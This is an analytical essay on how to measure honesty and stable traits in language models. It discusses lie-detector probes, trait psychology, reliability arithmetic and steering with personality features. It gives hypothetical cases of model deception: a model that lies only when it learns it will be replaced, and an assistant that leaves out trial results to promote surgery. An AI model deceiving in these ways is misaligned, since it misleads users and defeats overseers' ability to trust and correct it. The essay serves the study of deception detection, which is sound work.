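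Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works across subjects. If the direction that represents truth for cities is the opposite of the one for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two methods. By this standard, Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe was not uniform, since a long conversation about chakras reversed its readings for questions about chakras but not for general facts. The reversal alone doesn't show whether the model's belief changed or only how the model represents it. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs must be during a conversation.

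Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. In one illustration, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood should make it more likely to choose the newspaper. Use is hard to test in general because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, which write different things.

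These conditions concern the truth of whole sentences, so probing a single false word isn't enough to establish them. If a model writes that London is the capital of France, a researcher needs evidence, preferably from outside that sentence, that the model represents Paris as the capital.

### Whose belief, if the model is playing a role?

A model can also write as a character with its own beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie by the beliefs of the default assistant, meaning what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They check these beliefs by sampling five answers to each question. By their definition, a model playing a conspiracy theorist lies when it says the Moon landing was staged, although an actor who doesn't expect to be believed isn't lying under the traditional definition.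 The researchers accept that such statements aren't clear cases of deception, but argue that users see the same false content either way.

They collected 8,916 responses from three models prompted to play 15 characters, including flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt.

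Three further tests examined what the probes detect. The first asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In the second, false answers were more likely than true ones, and in the third, false answers agreed with a character's private belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one test, while a new linear probe passed all three. So a high score for dishonesty may mean only that an answer is unlikely or disobeys an instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* similarly found that probes for deceptive instructions didn't consistently rank a model's actual lies in a game.

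### From one response to a lasting trait

Calling a model honest means predicting that it will be honest in future conversations. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such predictions work for people.

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that broad traits predict behavior poorly, because measures of a trait in different situations rarely correlated above about 0.3. In a classic study of honesty from the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23, so a child who copied answers in class might not keep someone else's money.

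Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act, like a single exam question, mostly reflects chance and the particular occasion. In four studies, Epstein averaged people's behavior over more and more occasions, and the averages became highly stable.

The Spearman–Brown formula explains why. Suppose each reading is the sum of a stable part with variance *r* and independent noise with variance 1 − *r*, so that any two readings correlate at *r*. Averaging *n* readings keeps the stable part and divides the variance of the noise by *n*. The stable share of the average's variance, called its reliability, is

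R = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With *r* = 0.23, nine honesty tests have a combined reliability of 0.73. The same formula applies to a probe's scores at single tokens. If scores at two tokens of a response correlate at only 0.05 across responses, the mean of 20 tokens has a reliability of 0.51, and the mean of 100 tokens 0.84.

A reliable average can still measure the wrong thing. If a probe responds slightly to formal language and some responses are formal throughout, averaging over 100 tokens gives a very consistent measure of formality.

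Tokens from one response also aren't separate situations, because they all follow the same prompt. Suppose several versions of a model answer the same prompts, and researchers score each token with the same probe. Suppose also that 1% of the variance between versions in single-token scores comes from a version's lasting tendency, 4% from its particular reaction to a prompt, and 95% from noise at each token. The scores of two tokens in the same response then correlate at 0.05, as before. The table shows how much of the variance in the average score reflects the lasting tendency.

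| Prompts | Tokens per response | Total tokens | Share due to lasting tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 95% |

More tokens from one response can never raise the share above 20%. A hundred tokens from different conversations are more informative about the model than 10,000 from a single conversation.

### Traits as distributions

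In 2001, William Fleeson proposed a view of traits that allows for both Mischel's variability and Epstein's stability. Participants reported how they were behaving several times a day for two to three weeks. The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait, for example from very reserved to very outgoing, but differences between people's averages were almost perfectly stable. How much a person varied was also fairly stable. Fleeson concluded that a trait is a distribution of momentary states, with an average and a spread.

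On this view, a model could be honest in general without any constant activation. The local emotion representations in Claude are compatible with lasting emotional tendencies for the same reason. But two models that lie equally often on average can require very different precautions from a developer. One might lie in 5% of conversations of every kind, while the other lies only when it learns that it will be replaced, which happens in 5% of the test conversations. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that such if–then patterns are a stable part of personality.

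Situations also differ in how much they reveal about a trait. Careful and reckless drivers both usually stop at a red light, so psychologists call a red light a strong situation. An explicit instruction to lie is probably a strong situation for a language model. If nearly every model obeys, the lies are good training examples for a probe but provide little evidence about which models are dishonest.

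### Personality features in a language model

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tried to connect internal features, situations and behavior in one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They studied the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). For each trait, another language model wrote 500 pairs of sentences that described opposite reactions to the same situation. For example, after a friend's break-up, one person offers warm support and the other prefers practical logic.

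The team used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features and took each feature's highest value in each sentence. A feature became a candidate if it was active in at least 80 more sentences of one kind than of the other, and in at least 20% of the sentences of one kind. They then steered the model with each candidate at several strengths while it answered six questions about the trait. They kept a feature if the answers to at least one question stayed coherent and shifted clearly between the two poles.

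That rule is lenient, and the judging was also uncertain. In a check on 723 candidates, the language model that did the first round of judging accepted 286, a panel of psychologists accepted 138, and both accepted 103. Human review in the main procedure should have removed some of the mistakes.

The team selected one feature per trait for further tests. These features still distinguished the two kinds of sentence after the team reworded the sentences, although the difference for neuroticism fell from 274 sentences to 151. The table shows where each feature was often strongest and gives results from TRAIT, a test in which the model advises users in realistic situations. The TRAIT score is the share of valid answers that a person high in the trait would choose.

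| Trait | Tokens where the feature was often strongest | No steering | Feature added | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | "and", "gently", "offer", "empathy" | 0.705 | 0.785 | 0.628 |
| Conscientiousness | Full stops | 0.870 | 0.904 | 0.829 |
| Extraversion | "energy", "enthusiasm", punctuation | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.397 |
| Neuroticism | "and", "feel" | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.102 |
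| Openness | "and", "unconventional", "norms" | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.516 |

The conscientiousness feature had one of its three highest values at the full stop in 99.7% of the conscientious sentences where it was active. Like the slow features that fire at punctuation, it probably reflects the whole preceding phrase. The other features fired on both trait words and clause boundaries. But taking each feature's maximum favors features with a strong peak, so the method could easily have missed a weak, persistent signal.

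All five scores moved in the expected direction, though openness barely changed. At least 94% of answers remained valid. By comparison, a CAA vector for neuroticism left only 14% of answers valid when added and 28% when subtracted, often because the model repeated itself. A prompt describing the desired personality changed extraversion and openness more than the features did.

These scores are averages over many situations, so they don't show whether a feature had a similar effect in each. A rise in extraversion from 0.446 to 0.661 could come from a moderate shift in every situation or a large one in a few kinds of situation. Mischel raised the same question about people.

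The last experiment applied the same steering to SocialEval, a test of social abilities. Adding the conscientiousness feature raised accuracy on responsibility management from 57% to 62%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 45%. Adding the extraversion feature raised accuracy on expressive skill from 45% to 52% but lowered accuracy on goal regulation from 39% to 29%. Zhang and colleagues say these benefits and costs match those psychologists have found in people.

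Some of this evidence is weak. Steering with the extraversion feature raised the artistic skill score from 62% to 77%, but these percentages fit a test of only 13 questions, in which case the gain is two answers. Subtracting the conscientiousness feature lowered all 11 abilities reported for it, so it may have partly made the model less competent in general. The study also doesn't test whether the features' normal activity predicts how the unsteered model behaves. It shows that local features can shift behavior on several tasks, but not that the model has a stable personality.

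Training may not produce a stable personality either. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. In terms of the earlier calculation, such training mainly changes how the model reacts to particular prompts. A test with similar prompts would show a large and reliable improvement even if the model's lasting tendency had hardly changed.

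### Evidence for each claim

A lie is a statement, so a single token can't be one, but a researcher can reasonably claim that a token made a statement into one the model believed to be false. To support this, they could replace the token and check that the statement now agrees with the model's belief, which they would have to measure separately in a neutral conversation. They would also need to rule out fiction and role-play. The stronger claim, that the activation at the token represents dishonesty, requires a probe that distinguishes lies from honest mistakes with the same wording, and an intervention at that position that makes the model write the truth.

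Judging a whole response requires knowing the question, the information the model had, and what a reader would conclude. For the knee surgery reply, a researcher could show some people the reply and others the full trial, then compare how much benefit each group expects from surgery after two years. They should also check that the assistant can report the two-year results when asked directly. They could then remove the instruction to promote surgery, or tell the assistant to promote physiotherapy instead. If the assistant left out whichever results made the promoted treatment look worse, deception would be a better explanation than careless summarizing. A probe would add to this evidence if it scored the reply higher for deception than an identical reply from a run in which the assistant had not seen the two-year results.

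A claim about a model's honesty needs evidence from many separate situations, including some where the prompt doesn't push strongly toward honesty or lying. If a model tells no lies in 300 independent conversations, it probably lies in fewer than 1% of conversations of that kind, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one lie about 95% of the time. Making the conversations longer wouldn't increase the number of separate situations tested. The result also wouldn't cover kinds of conversation that the test left out. To show that training had made a model honest, a developer would therefore have to test it in whole categories of situation that the training never included.
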